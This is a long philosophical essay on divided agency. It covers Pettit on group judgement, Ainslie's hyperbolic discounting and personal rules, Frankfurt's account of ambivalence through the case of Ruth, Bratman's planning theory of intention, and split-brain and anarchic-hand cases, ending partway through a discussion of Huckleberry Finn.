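Pettit argues against just voting on the sacrifice, because a group with a purpose has to make many judgements over time, and the earlier ones bear on the later ones. A political party might vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to decide in September whether to increase its other spending. Each policy may have a majority even though the party can't carry out all three. If it adopted them all, voters would soon stop taking it seriously. It could abandon an earlier promise, but if it did this every time, nobody could rely on what it said.

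Pettit thinks something similar holds for anything that has beliefs and intentions. If it believes p and learns that p implies q, it must come to believe q or give up one of its other beliefs, at least in favourable conditions. So if the woman has concluded that the company is sound and later that the manager is honest, she can't then consult her parts on whether both are true. She has to accept both or reconsider one of her earlier conclusions. Either way, she disagrees with most of her parts about something. A coherent whole must therefore sometimes override the majority of its parts on a question, so its attitudes can't all be summaries of theirs.

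If the workers accept the reasons as a group and then vote the sacrifice down, they are much like the man who left the tram against his own judgement. *Akrasia, collective and individual* covers both cases by defining an agent as akratic if it fails to act as required even though conditions are favourable and nothing in it has malfunctioned.

The overriding doesn't require a ruling part. Pettit imagines a chairperson who calls for a show of hands on each reason and derives the outcome logically from the votes, without adding an opinion about the pay rise. In a mind, a habit of drawing conclusions from existing beliefs could do the same job. Such a habit would be a settled procedure of the kind the constitutional model describes.

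But something still has to determine which questions come first. List and Pettit point out that nothing independently identifies the premises, and people often disagree about which propositions they are. The woman could start from her doubt that both the company is sound and the manager is honest, add her confidence in the company's accounts, and conclude that the manager is lying to her. Both lines of reasoning are valid, so she can't choose between them by logic alone. This is the same problem as with the weights, but with less arithmetic.

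Rovane denies that a group's will must be a function of its members' individual views. She argues that when people achieve rationality as a group, parts of their mental lives make up the group's thoughts, which proceed from the group's own point of view. Applied to one person, this suggests that the woman as a whole thinks about the jobs, without her parts first having preferences that something then combines. Some of what we were calling her parts' opinions are steps in that thinking. This seems right about an ordinary person choosing a job, but it helps much less with someone whose parts seem to go on thinking separately.

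### Drinking at parties

Votes and sums treat a person's motives as if they were all present at once with fixed strengths. The psychiatrist George Ainslie begins with motives whose strength changes as rewards get closer, and tries to explain how they could reach a settlement among themselves. On his account, a reward's present value is

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. This is *hyperbolic discounting*.

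Suppose the woman who had given up alcohol for a month and was offered wine at a party values the wine at 55 when she drinks it. She values waking the next day with a clear head and a kept resolution at 100 when that morning comes. If k is 1 per day, then at the party the wine is worth 55 to her and the next morning only 100/2, or 50, so she drinks. Ten days before the party, the wine is worth 55/11, or 5, and the morning after is worth 100/12, or 8.33, so she sincerely prefers not to drink. Her preference reverses about five hours before she can drink the wine.

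Economists often assume that people discount *exponentially*, losing the same proportion of a reward's value for each day of delay. If each day of delay halved a reward's value for her, then at the party the wine would again be worth 55 and the morning 50. Ten days earlier, both values would be about a thousandth as large, but the wine would still be worth more, so she would never change her mind and would have nothing to resist.

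Scott-Kakures (2002), in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, describes a demonstration in which Ainslie asks a roomful of people to choose between a cheque for $100 that they can cash now and one for $200 that they can cash in three years. More than half usually take the $100. He then offers them $100 in six years or $200 in nine, and almost everyone chooses the $200, although the cheques are still three years apart.

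The woman can do several things before the party, while she still prefers not to drink. Ainslie discusses controlling one's attention, preparing one's emotions, and binding oneself from outside, as when a spendthrift hands over his wallet before going into a shop. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who kept himself working on a boring problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. Minsky knew the rival had never been interested in such problems.

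### Self-control by precedent

The most important tactic Ainslie describes is the personal rule. Suppose the woman expects three parties, ten days apart, with the same choice at each. The table shows how much she values each plan at the first party, when the glass is already within reach.

| Plan | Value at the first party |
| --- | --- |
| Drink at all three | 55 + 5 + 2.62 = 62.62 |
| Refuse at all three | 50 + 8.33 + 4.55 = 62.88 |
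| Drink tonight, refuse at the other two | 55 + 8.33 + 4.55 = 67.88 |

If she has to choose the same thing at every party, she now prefers to refuse, even though she would drink if tonight were all that mattered. Distant mornings lose value more slowly than they would under exponential discounting, so their combined value can outweigh that of one nearby glass. Two parties wouldn't be enough, since drinking at both would be worth 60 and refusing at both would be worth 58.33.

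But she doesn't have to choose the same thing each time, and the best plan is to drink tonight and refuse later. Ainslie describes the difficulty as how to keep a short-range interest from leading her to make an exception "just this once". He answers that she treats tonight's choice as a precedent. If she drinks tonight, she will have less reason to expect herself to refuse next time, and without that expectation she can't include the later mornings in her calculation, so she stands to lose more than one morning's clear head.

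He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating once but everyone does badly if cheating becomes normal. At each party, her interest at that moment wants an exemption from the rule while the others keep it. It keeps the rule because it also wants the later mornings, which cheating would endanger. No part of her has to give orders, and "the will" is a name for the bargaining. Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that discount curves of this shape are enough to predict self-control.

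The account also explains why excuses matter so much to people who are trying to give something up. Someone who is giving up alcohol can drink a toast at her daughter's wedding without losing faith in herself, because the occasion sets little precedent for an ordinary Saturday. Drinking to celebrate the end of a rain shower could damage that faith, since excuses like that come up all the time.

### Is bargaining enough?

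The bargain is fragile with the numbers above. Even if refusing tonight guaranteed that she would refuse at the other two parties, she would do better to drink unless she were about 95 per cent sure that drinking tonight would lead her to drink at both of them. With a fourth party the figure falls to about 76 per cent, so the bargain is more stable for someone who looks further ahead. This seems realistic, since a person with one more party before moving to a country without alcohol has little reason to worry about setting a precedent.

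Scott-Kakures observes that preference reversal explains a person who changes her mind at the party and then changes it back, but not *akrasia*, which is what philosophers want to explain. Our drinker picked up the wine while still thinking that she shouldn't, but the formula gives her only a preference for wine at that moment.

Ainslie replies that her belief that she shouldn't drink is itself a bargaining move, a weak personal rule that has failed. He says people like to think of value as something they discover, because a rule that looks like a belief is more stable. This ingenious reply may well describe some resolutions, but she presumably also believes that she'll have a headache tomorrow, and that belief isn't a bargaining move. Scott-Kakures wanted to hear more about the point, and wondered whether the theory explains *akrasia* or only represents it.

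He also raises Bratman's worry about whether refusing today gives the woman a reason to refuse tomorrow. She seems to use her past behaviour as evidence about what she will do, as her friends might, which is predicting rather than deciding. This is close to Korsgaard's point that someone making up her mind cannot just wait to see which desire wins.

Ainslie can say that the prediction changes what her options are worth, and that this gives her a reason to refuse. The reply is partly circular, since her refusals count as precedents only because she treats them as precedents. But it is rational to accept a banknote, even though people accept banknotes only because they expect others to. It is still unclear how she could reasonably start to trust herself after years of lapses, when all the evidence is against it.

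Ainslie thinks even successful rules can make people rigid and compulsive, turn a small lapse into a disaster, and encourage people to deceive themselves about whether they have lapsed. Someone who can never have a glass of wine at a wedding, for fear of what it would prove, has good self-control but may not have a very good life. It is hard to say that her rule simply expresses the overall balance of her motives.

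The bargaining also assumes a good deal of unity already, though not a ruler. Her interests at different parties have to share a memory of earlier choices and a concern for later rewards, and she has to be able to see tonight as one of a series. By her own account, Robin Grimsley didn't remember what Jennifer did, so she couldn't have treated Jennifer's drinking as a precedent or reassured Jennifer by staying sober herself.

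The outcome of the bargaining also depends on what the woman expects herself to do later, not only on how strong her motives are. If she expects to drink at the later parties whatever she does tonight, drinking tonight is worth 62.62 and refusing only 57.62, so she drinks and confirms her expectation. If she expects her later choices to follow tonight's, she refuses and confirms that expectation instead. The wine and the clear head are worth the same to her in both cases, so someone who knew the strength of her every motive would still need to know what she had come to expect of herself to tell which she preferred.

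## What does a person want when their motives have not been integrated?

The woman at the party prefers either to drink the wine or to keep a clear head, and we can tell which once we know what she expects of herself. Frankfurt thinks some people's motives don't give them a preference at all, so knowing more about them wouldn't reveal one.

Suppose Ruth has been married to Daniel for twenty years. He has done nothing terrible. She loves him and wants to stay, but she also wants to leave and live alone, which she has never done. She talks to her sister as if the marriage were nearly over. When she and Daniel cook together on Sunday evenings, she can't imagine leaving. She has viewed the same flat twice, and between the two visits she and Daniel chose tiles for a new kitchen. She has asked herself whether either wish is a passing mood, and she stands by both.

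### Two kinds of inner conflict

Many inner conflicts aren't like Ruth's. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines being horrified by a sudden, unexplained desire to kill the son he adores. The desire is real and may reveal something about his unconscious, but he denies that he wants to kill his son or has even a weak reason to do it.

On Frankfurt's view, having a desire doesn't by itself give a person a reason to satisfy it. It gives him the problem of whether to identify with the desire or externalise it. If he identifies with it, he gives its satisfaction some place, however low, among his priorities, whereas if he externalises it, he gives it none. He can identify with a desire without enthusiasm, even out of weary resignation.

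The father is in conflict with his desire, but he isn't divided about it, and neither is the unwilling addict who hates his craving. Ambivalence, in Frankfurt's sense, is different. Ventham and Coninx, in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, quote his two conditions. First, the opposed motives must be opposed by their nature, not because of circumstances. Someone who wants both pistachio ice cream and lemon sorbet but can afford only one scoop isn't ambivalent. Second, both motives must belong to the person's own will. ("Will" here means everything she identifies with, and not only the desire that moves her to act.)

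Ruth meets the second condition because she stands by both wishes. She also seems to meet the first, since it is impossible to both leave and not leave. But perhaps what she wants deep down is Daniel's company and some solitude, and a bigger house might give her both. Feldman and Hazlett reply to an objection of this kind in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, arguing that it would make ambivalence very rare or even non-existent. By that reasoning, a smoker who is torn about smoking wants only pleasure and good health deep down, and these conflict because of facts about tobacco. The reply is fair, but it means that the first condition rules out little, since we can redescribe almost any conflict as wanting to do something and wanting not to.

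Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, finds an ambiguity in the second condition. Frankfurt sometimes describes people who can't decide whether to side with a desire at all, and sometimes people who can't rank the desires they already side with. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must either kill his daughter or fail his army. He has no doubt that the wish to spare her and the wish to serve the army are both his own, but he can't rank them. Ruth is in the same position. If she suspected that her wish to leave was really her sister's idea, she might find out by avoiding her sister for a month, but that wouldn't help her rank two wishes she already accepts.

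### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt calls the opposite of ambivalence wholeheartedness. As Feldman and Hazlett define the terms, a person is wholehearted when the desires she identifies with are consistent, and ambivalent when they aren't. Desires she doesn't identify with needn't go away or even weaken for her to be wholehearted. The unwilling addict is therefore wholehearted, even though he always gives in to his desire for the drug.

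An ambivalent person has no settled will. In a passage that Swindell quotes, Frankfurt writes that such a person neither prefers one alternative to the other nor likes them equally. Elsewhere he writes that the person doesn't know what he really wants, but Feldman and Hazlett point out that this is misleading, because on Frankfurt's view an ambivalent person such as Ruth has no real preference to discover.

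Frankfurt's account of caring helps to explain why this condition can last. To care about something is to want to go on wanting it. If you feel like flicking a crumb off the table, you won't mind if the wish disappears before you do it. Ruth would mind losing either her wish to be with Daniel or her wish for a life of her own, so she helps to keep both alive. On Frankfurt's view, she also can't end the conflict just by deciding to, because we don't directly control what we love.

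Frankfurt considers ambivalence a "disease of the will" for two main reasons. First, he compares it to self-contradiction, since contradictory beliefs can't both be true, and a divided will moves a person in contrary directions. Second, he thinks it makes a person less free. On his account, people's wills are free when they want to be moved by the desires that move them. Whatever Ruth does, she will act on a desire that something else she stands for opposes.

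### She wants both

The simplest description of Ruth is that she wants to leave and wants to stay. It predicts that she will notice both advertisements for flats and Daniel's good moods, that she will take small steps in either direction when those steps are easy, and that she will miss whichever life she gives up. If Daniel left her, we should expect her to feel both relief and grief.

Feldman and Hazlett think conflicts like this don't justify Plato's division of the soul. Leontius can want to look at the corpses and also want *not to look*, even though he can't both have and lack the desire to look.

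From this description we can infer that Ruth would be interested to hear that the rent had come down, but not that she wants to both leave and stay. In general, wanting A and wanting not-A doesn't entail wanting A-and-not-A. Feldman and Hazlett give the example of Sergio, who has been going out with David for a few months. They dance, hike and love the same silly 1980s television shows, but David groans whenever Sergio starts to analyse one. Sergio wants to go on seeing David and also wants to break up with him. He doesn't want to do both, which would be impossible, but either desire could be satisfied on its own.

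The same is true of beliefs. An author may believe every statement in her book and also believe that at least one of them is false, since she knows that books usually contain errors. Her beliefs can't all be true, but she doesn't believe any single contradictory statement.

This first description can mislead because it fits the unwilling addict equally well, though he disowns one of his wishes and Ruth stands by both of hers. It also misleads people who hear only half of it. A letting agent who hears only that Ruth wants to leave her husband, which is true, will expect her to rent a home.

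### Why intentions are different

Suppose Ruth now intends to spend September living alone in the flat, and also intends to spend it at home with Daniel, fitting the kitchen. Intending both is a mistake in a way that merely wanting both was not.

Feldman and Hazlett report Bratman's explanation that intentions are parts of a system for coordinating what we do. Once Ruth intends to move, she can book a van and give her sister a date. If she also intends to stay, she may book the tiler for the same morning as the van. A person who intends A and intends B is under pressure to have a plan for doing both, and if she learns that she can't do both, she has to drop or change one of the intentions.

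Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, observes that two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, whereas two conflicting desires may both be for something worth wanting. Learning that two desires conflict doesn't by itself give a person reason to abandon either. Because we act to change the world, it can make sense to keep both aims and try to change whatever makes them conflict. Ruth might, for example, ask Daniel whether he would mind her living alone for half the year.

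Her intentions can therefore be consistent even if her desires aren't and she can't rank the two lives. To intend something, she needs a plan she can carry out, but the plan needn't come from a preference that takes all her motives into account. Her visits to the flat and her choice of tiles don't show that her intentions are inconsistent, because she may intend only to keep both options open.

### She wants neither, all things considered

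This description concerns Ruth's overall verdict. Someone who compares two ways of living could conclude that one is better or that they are equally good. Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, counts people as ambivalent only if they can't reach either conclusion.

We can test whether Ruth values the two lives exactly equally by offering her something small. If she does, a month's free rent should be enough to make her take the flat. The second description predicts that neither free rent nor a better oven at home will settle the matter. In this respect she is like the woman whose three job offers the unanimity rule left unranked.

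If Ruth signs the lease on Friday, we can't infer that she preferred to leave all along or that she would be happy to toss a coin.

"She wants neither" misleadingly sounds as if she doesn't care or would rather have some third thing. Daniel might well hear "She doesn't prefer to leave" as "she prefers not to leave". The description would also fit someone who had never thought about either life, so it leaves out how strongly Ruth feels about both.

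### Part of her wants each

People often say that part of someone wants one thing and another part wants something else. Feldman and Hazlett list several things this might mean in Sergio's case. He may love David on some days and not on others, or love some things about him and not others. He may love David only half-heartedly, or there may be no fact of the matter about whether he does.

Work on inconsistent beliefs gives talk of a mind's parts a more exact meaning. In 1982 the American philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he hadn't believed everything that follows from a contradiction, because he had never used all three together. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and different fragments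 guided him in different situations.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea by specifying what information is available to a person for which purpose. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. We can describe Ruth similarly if we include desires as well as information.

| Situation | What guides Ruth |
| --- | --- |
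| Talking to her sister | She wants to live alone, and she can afford the rent |
| Cooking with Daniel on Sunday | She wants to stay, and the kitchen will be ready by June |
| Lying awake at three in the morning | All of these |

The first two rows predict her behaviour well, but we can draw inferences only within each row. When she is with her sister, her wish to live alone combines with her belief about the rent, so we can infer that she may ring the landlord from her sister's house. We can't infer that she will think about the kitchen while she is on the phone.

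The third row shows where this description misleads. Wishes can't keep a person awake if they never guide her at the same time. Frankfurt's ambivalent person is on both sides at once, so fragmentation better describes somebody who leads a double life without thinking much about it. The word "part" may also suggest that one small agent in Ruth packs and another unpacks. Her behaviour doesn't require that, since on Sunday she remembers what she said to her sister on Saturday and is embarrassed by it.

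### She is somewhere in between

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a person can be in between believing something and not believing it. *In Between* (2001) presents cases in which neither description is quite accurate. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he gives the example of people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior.

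On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a typical believer would. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* explains that these dispositions include how a person tends to think, feel and behave. Someone who has many of them but lacks many others is in between believing and not believing. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, criticises the account but grants that there seems to be no clear answer to what the person really believes in such cases.

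The approach also extends to wanting. A typical person who wants to leave a marriage looks for flats, saves money, feels lighter when she imagines living alone, and is disappointed if somebody else takes a flat she was considering. Ruth does the first three, but she is relieved when the estate agent mentions that another couple has seen the flat. "Wants to leave" therefore fits her in some respects and not in others, as does "wants to stay".

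This description predicts her behaviour in more detail than any of the others, because it amounts to a list of what she tends to do and feel, and when. But we can infer very little from it. Normally, we can assume that somebody saving up for a flat will be disappointed to lose it, but with Ruth we have to check each disposition separately.

It also leaves out what makes her condition a conflict. A woman whose wish to leave had been fading gradually for a year might have the same mixture of dispositions without being torn. *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015) acknowledges that Schwitzgebel's account of belief similarly has trouble explaining what has gone wrong in many in-between cases. An absent-minded person and a self-deceiver may both be in between, but we would criticise them differently.

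### There is no fact of the matter

Finally, we could say that there is no fact about whether Ruth wants to leave. This is more extreme than the previous description, which allowed plenty of facts about what she wants but no single word for them. If it is right, we should expect her answers to keep varying with who asks and how, and neither more therapy nor more honesty to reveal which answer was right.

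An interpretationist has a good reason to accept this description if two interpretations of Ruth's behaviour are equally good and no other is better. The interpretationist can still infer whatever both interpretations include, for example that Ruth wants Daniel to hear of her decision before the neighbours do. Someone who thinks that desires are inner states will be less willing to accept the description, because Ruth may have both a desire to leave and a desire to stay. But even on that view, there may be no further state of preferring one overall.

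Other people may use the description too early. Ruth may have a preference but be afraid to admit it. If she leaves and later says she had known for years, it is often hard to tell whether she is reporting something she discovered or making her past sound neater than it was. The description also makes her sound indifferent, even though she badly wants two things.

The five descriptions conflict less than they seem to, partly because "want" can mean either a single desire or an overall preference. According to a review of his book *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt complained that philosophers' notion of wanting is "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp". In the first sense, Ruth wants both lives. She has no overall preference, so there is no fact about which life she prefers. This answer also fits Frankfurt's account, whether or not we accept his view that her condition is a disease.

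### The case for ambivalence

Ventham and Coninx defend ambivalence with the example of Aoife, an academic who has a chance to move to an institute in Italy. Her career matters deeply to her, and so do her partner, family and friends at home. They argue that if she felt no pull from one side, she would be missing something of real value. Wanting both also makes her investigate both, so she listens when people talk about Italy and imagines what she would miss at home.

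Feldman and Hazlett's strongest case is John, who grew up in an Inuit community in Canada and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he comes to care just as deeply about animals. When he goes home for the summer, he wants to join the hunt and also wants not to. John thinks that the wholehearted hunters and the wholehearted activists are both missing something, and that he would be too if he sided entirely with either group.

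One could object that John might reject the hunt wholeheartedly and still understand what is good about it. Feldman and Hazlett consider a similar objection about Sergio, who might commit himself to David without forgetting David's faults. They reply that we should ask what *would* happen, not what *could*, and that people who love wholeheartedly often become blind to faults. That is true of some people, but their reply makes the case for ambivalence depend on a weakness, since someone who could keep both goods in view without being torn wouldn't need to be ambivalent.

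But Frankfurt's own remedy has a problem. In his 2004 book, he writes that people who resolve their ambivalence place themselves behind one impulse and "not at all behind the other". If Ruth did this and left, her love for Daniel would have the same standing as the father's impulse to kill his son, and would give her no reason to do anything. Yet her love seems to give her an excellent reason to break the news gently, and to reconsider if her circumstances change.

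Frankfurt suggests a milder view in the lectures that describe the father's impulse, also given in 2004. There he says that a person can identify with a desire while giving it a low priority. Ruth could then put leaving first and still care about Daniel. The American philosopher Justin Coates recommends something similar. As Ventham and Coninx explain, he thinks a person can act on one desire while still identifying with the other. If Frankfurt takes the milder view, he and Coates might disagree mostly about whether to call the result ambivalence.

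Moran adds that people can achieve wholeheartedness too easily, by caring about less. Ruth could end her conflict by becoming cold towards Daniel, just as someone could avoid contradicting himself by having very few opinions. *Wholehearted Love* argues that, given Frankfurt's other commitments, dissociating oneself from a desire amounts to little more than self-deception. That may be too harsh on the father, whose horror at his impulse is sincere, but it would apply to Ruth if she told herself that she had never really loved her husband.

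### Wanting to live and wanting to die

Ventham and Coninx apply their defence of ambivalence to suicide. They report that many people who think about suicide want both to die and to live. They argue that this ambivalence isn't a sign that someone's agency is working badly, so it can't by itself justify overriding the person's choices with an intrusive intervention. Other facts about the person's situation may justify one, including the desire to die itself.

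They also think that encouraging ambivalence can save lives. When someone is determined to die, reviving the wish to live gives them time to reconsider and other people time to help. Research they cite suggests that the two wishes aren't simply opposite ends of one scale. A strong wish to live protects people, but a weaker wish to die doesn't reliably predict what they will do. Patients whose wish to live is at least as strong as their wish to die are less likely to die by suicide.

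This is a good reason not to treat wholeheartedness as valuable regardless of what it is about. We also can't assume that people in this state will resolve their conflict well if they reflect on it sincerely. Ventham and Coninx mention evidence of a weak to moderate link between suicide risk and believing oneself to be a burden. Someone who falsely believes this may reach a terrible conclusion while trying to do what is best for other people.

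Their argument about intervention is limited, because ambivalence can matter to whether others should step in even if it is not a defect. If a person who wants to die also wants to live, someone who helps them stay safe is acting on one of that person's own desires as well as against the other.

### A defect or an accurate response?

Unintegrated motives can accurately reflect what is worth wanting. If life with Daniel and life alone would each be good in ways the other couldn't be, Ruth's desires capture this better than a single clear preference would. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* goes further and proposes replacing wholeheartedness, as an ideal of integrity, with humility about a self that is multiple and precarious.

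But Frankfurt has a point that a person also has to act. Aoife could take the job in Italy and then fly home so often that she did badly at both her work and her relationships. Ventham and Coninx acknowledge this risk but blame it on poor management of ambivalence, not on ambivalence itself. That seems right, since a wholehearted person can manage things badly too. The delay may also hurt other people. Feldman and Hazlett say that Sergio's fickleness looks more like a problem for David than for Sergio. Similarly, Daniel probably wants to know whether to order the tiles.

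Gunnarsson thinks that being true to oneself can sometimes mean living two lives while still trying to decide between them. He adapts the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value life as a criminal. In his version, the agent is a policeman in Berlin on weekdays and a criminal in New York at weekends. The agent is hard to admire, but the cities are far enough apart that neither job need undo the other. Gunnarsson distinguishes him from someone who has stopped comparing the two lives and pursues each one separately. The ambivalent agent still has to answer the single question of how he should live, and both lives bear on it.

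This suggests that a person can be one agent without having integrated desires. Ruth considers both wishes together, remembers what she has done about each, and treats the choice as hers to make. She may even be settled in thinking that a woman in her position ought to be torn. She could endorse being torn for now without endorsing either wish over the other, so it isn't obvious that Frankfurt is right to deny that anyone can wholeheartedly want to be ambivalent.

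Her agency would be defective if she couldn't form a plan when she needed one, or if she kept making plans that undermined each other. She can want both lives without having either problem. If she signs the lease on Friday, she may intend to leave and still want to stay as much as she did on Thursday.

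## When is it wrong to say that the agent intended what was done?

Ruth's signature on the lease doesn't by itself show that she intends to leave Daniel. People sign things to end an argument, or because a letting agent expects them to. Whether she intends to go depends largely on how she thinks and plans afterwards. Bratman's planning theory of intention describes the thinking and planning we should expect if she does.

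### What an intention does

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of plans that start out partial. If Ruth intends to move into the flat in September, her intention does three things:

- *It settles a question.* She stops asking herself whether to move, unless something happens to reopen the matter.
- *It guides her choice of means.* She needs a van, so she has to work out how to get one.
- *It constrains her other plans.* She can't also agree to look after her sister's house that month.

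A desire doesn't have to do any of this, which is why Ruth could want both lives but couldn't sensibly intend both. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) says he can intend something without being confident of success. He can intend to stop at the bookshop on his way home while knowing that he may well forget once he is on his bike.

Bratman argues that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he tries to guide a missile into a target. Both games are hard. He knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He tries for each anyway, because that improves his chances of a reward, and he hits target 1.

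The man seems to have hit target 1 intentionally. He wanted to hit it, he watched it as he steered, his skill got the missile there, and he stopped when he saw he had hit it. If it follows that he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying for both in the same way. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so it would be irrational to have both intentions, and his strategy isn't irrational. Bratman concludes that the man hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it. He may have intended only to try for each target.

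According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main objection, from Hugh McCann, is that this view multiplies states that resemble intentions. One could say instead that the man intends to hit each target, and that the demand for consistency has exceptions. The dispute matters less for divided minds than it might seem, because on either view someone can do a thing intentionally without having a plan that fits it together with all her other aims.

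### From a part's intention to a person's

A part of a mind could plan in this way on a small scale. Jennifer, the alter who Robin Grimsley said had driven drunk, may have decided to drive, looked for the keys and turned down a lift. Robin might have promised to lend a neighbour the car that evening, with no chance to notice that the two plans clashed. The intention to drive would then have guided Jennifer's planning but not Robin's.

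Bratman's examples concern people without such divisions. But if we apply his theory to a psychology with parts, it seems to follow that the whole person intends something only if the intention has its effects beyond the part in which it began:

1. The parts that can start actions treat the question as settled. They can include opposed desires, but these don't lead to action against the plan unless the person reopens the question.
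2. Anything the person knows can affect how she carries out the plan, whichever part she learned it through.
3. If an incompatible plan forms in another part, the clash can come to light, so that she can drop or change one of the plans.

Nobody meets these conditions all the time. A man who intends to give up sugar may stir two spoonfuls into his tea while talking, then pour it away when he notices. The conditions describe what normally happens, so a few lapses don't show that he lacked the intention.

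Intending to do something also doesn't require enthusiasm or good judgement. Ruth can intend to leave while badly wanting to stay. The woman who drank the wine at the party intended to drink it, although she thought she shouldn't. She was aware of both her resolution and the glass, and she reconsidered whether to drink, if only for a moment.

### The anarchic hand

In a typical case of anarchic hand syndrome, a patient buttons her shirt with one hand while the other unbuttons it. It would be wrong to say that she intended to undo her shirt. Undoing a button takes some skill, and the hand's movements seem to have a goal, so they aren't twitches. But the patient has decided to get dressed, and she may tell the hand to stop or hold it down. Knowing that she is late for lunch doesn't change what the hand does either.

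It may also be wrong to say that a part of her intended it. Schechter thinks intentional agency probably doesn't control anarchic hands at all. She contrasts them with the left hands of split-brain patients who are cross-cueing, which experimenters have had to stop by saying, "Don't write!" Those hands write on the right hand, where the left hemisphere can feel the message, rather than on the table or the left leg, where writing would be useless.

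O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, holds that intentional agents have the capacity to change their behaviour when they meet obstacles and to revise their information. If a bee keeps trying to reach nectar despite plenty of evidence that it can't get past a barrier, O'Brien thinks this is a reason to doubt that the bee is an intentional agent. We could test the patient's hand in a similar way by sewing up her buttonholes and seeing whether it kept plucking at the buttons or tried pulling the shirt over her head. One test wouldn't settle the matter, since O'Brien also points out that people sometimes act compulsively and inflexibly but are still intentional agents.

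### Results that no part aimed at

Bill Jenkins, the split-brain patient, scored zero with the coloured blocks, presumably because both hemispheres were trying to make the pattern and got in each other's way. Someone who saw only the score might have thought he was spoiling the test on purpose.

The same thing can happen without surgery. Suppose Ruth asks the landlord for another week instead of signing on Friday. She also asks the kitchen fitters to wait, because she may be leaving. The landlord lets the flat to another couple and the fitters take a different job, so she gets neither the flat nor the new kitchen. Her sister concludes that Ruth meant to stay stuck all along.

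Neither of Ruth's wishes was to lose the flat. Her sister could be right, but she would need evidence that some part of Ruth was aiming at that result. One test is what Ruth would have done if the landlord had offered to hold the flat for a month. If she would have accepted gratefully, her delays were intentional but losing the flat wasn't. If she would have kept inventing excuses, she may have been aiming at delay itself, perhaps because she was afraid to choose.

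### The half-built boat

Owen is building a boat in his garage. For a few months he buys timber and brass fittings and works on the boat every evening. Then the project strikes him as a waste of money, and he sells the fittings. By spring he is buying fittings again. After five years of this, his bank statements look like those of a small, not very successful trader in boat parts.

Owen intended each purchase and each sale, but he never intended to trade in boat parts, because none of his plans included both buying and selling. When he was buying, he meant to finish the boat, and when he was selling, he meant to get rid of it.

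People can change their aims without being like Owen. If he had sold everything once, because his back hurt and he had lost interest, he would simply have changed his mind. Someone can also alternate according to a plan, like a farmer who grows wheat one year and beans the next. Millgram argues that human lives normally come in segments, because people specialise in one thing and later in another, with different standards for what matters. He thinks this is quite different from having a fragmented mind. A lawyer who retrains as a carpenter at fifty may judge her days by new standards, but she doesn't keep switching back to the law and getting rid of her tools.

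Bratman (2016) counts stability over time among the norms for plans. Owen's plans aren't stable, but more importantly, he doesn't revise them either. In spring he doesn't treat anything he learnt from the autumn as a reason against buying, and each aim returns much as it was.

### The chicken and the shovel

In the 1970s the American neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested P.S., one of the split-brain patients about whom Schechter is fairly confident. They briefly showed him two pictures at once: a chicken's claw on the right, which only his left hemisphere received, and a snowy scene on the left, which only his right hemisphere received. He then had to point to the pictures that went with what he had seen, from a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

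Both choices made sense, since people use shovels to clear snow. But when the researchers asked P.S. why he had made them, his left hemisphere, which hadn't received the snow scene, had to produce the answer. He explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, when he could have said that he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel.

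The experiment works because the researchers know what prompted the left hand's choice, while the speaking hemisphere can see the choice but not what prompted it. If the researchers hadn't known either, nobody would have had any reason to doubt P.S.'s explanation, which he presumably believed himself. The man who had lost his friend could likewise have explained each sharp reply as an answer to an offhand remark.

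P.S. may still have pointed to the shovel intentionally, since his right hemisphere may well have intended to choose something that matched the snow. But we can't say that he pointed to it intending to match the chicken, or because of the shed. He might also have taken the question to be how a shovel *could* go with a claw, in which case he gave a reasonable answer and wasn't reporting a motive.

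The experiment shows that a sincere and fluent explanation can come from a part of the mind that had nothing to do with the action. People often cite it as evidence that everyone invents reasons after the fact, but it is weak evidence for that, because surgeons had cut the connection through which P.S. would normally have learned about the snow.

### Not knowing what someone intended

From across a restaurant, we see a stranger's left hand sweep a glass off the table. He may be angry, clumsy or ill. We can't yet say whether he intended to break the glass.

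A complete record of Owen's thoughts and purchases would only make it clearer that he had no plan to trade. But if we knew more about the stranger, we might learn that he had just told his companion he would break the glass if she mentioned his brother again.

If Robin Grimsley told the truth about her memory, it is an open question whether she as a whole intended to drive. If she didn't, she may have intended it in the ordinary way. Such cases are easy to confuse when the evidence comes mainly from the person's own account. Finding out whether that account is accurate is a different task from deciding what follows if it is.

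### Huckleberry Finn

Another approach is to ask how much of a person an act reflects. The best-known example is Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's 1884 novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, who is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report him. But when he meets two men looking for runaways, he can't do it, and tells them the man on his raft is white. When they decide to check, he leads them to think there is smallpox on board, and they keep away.

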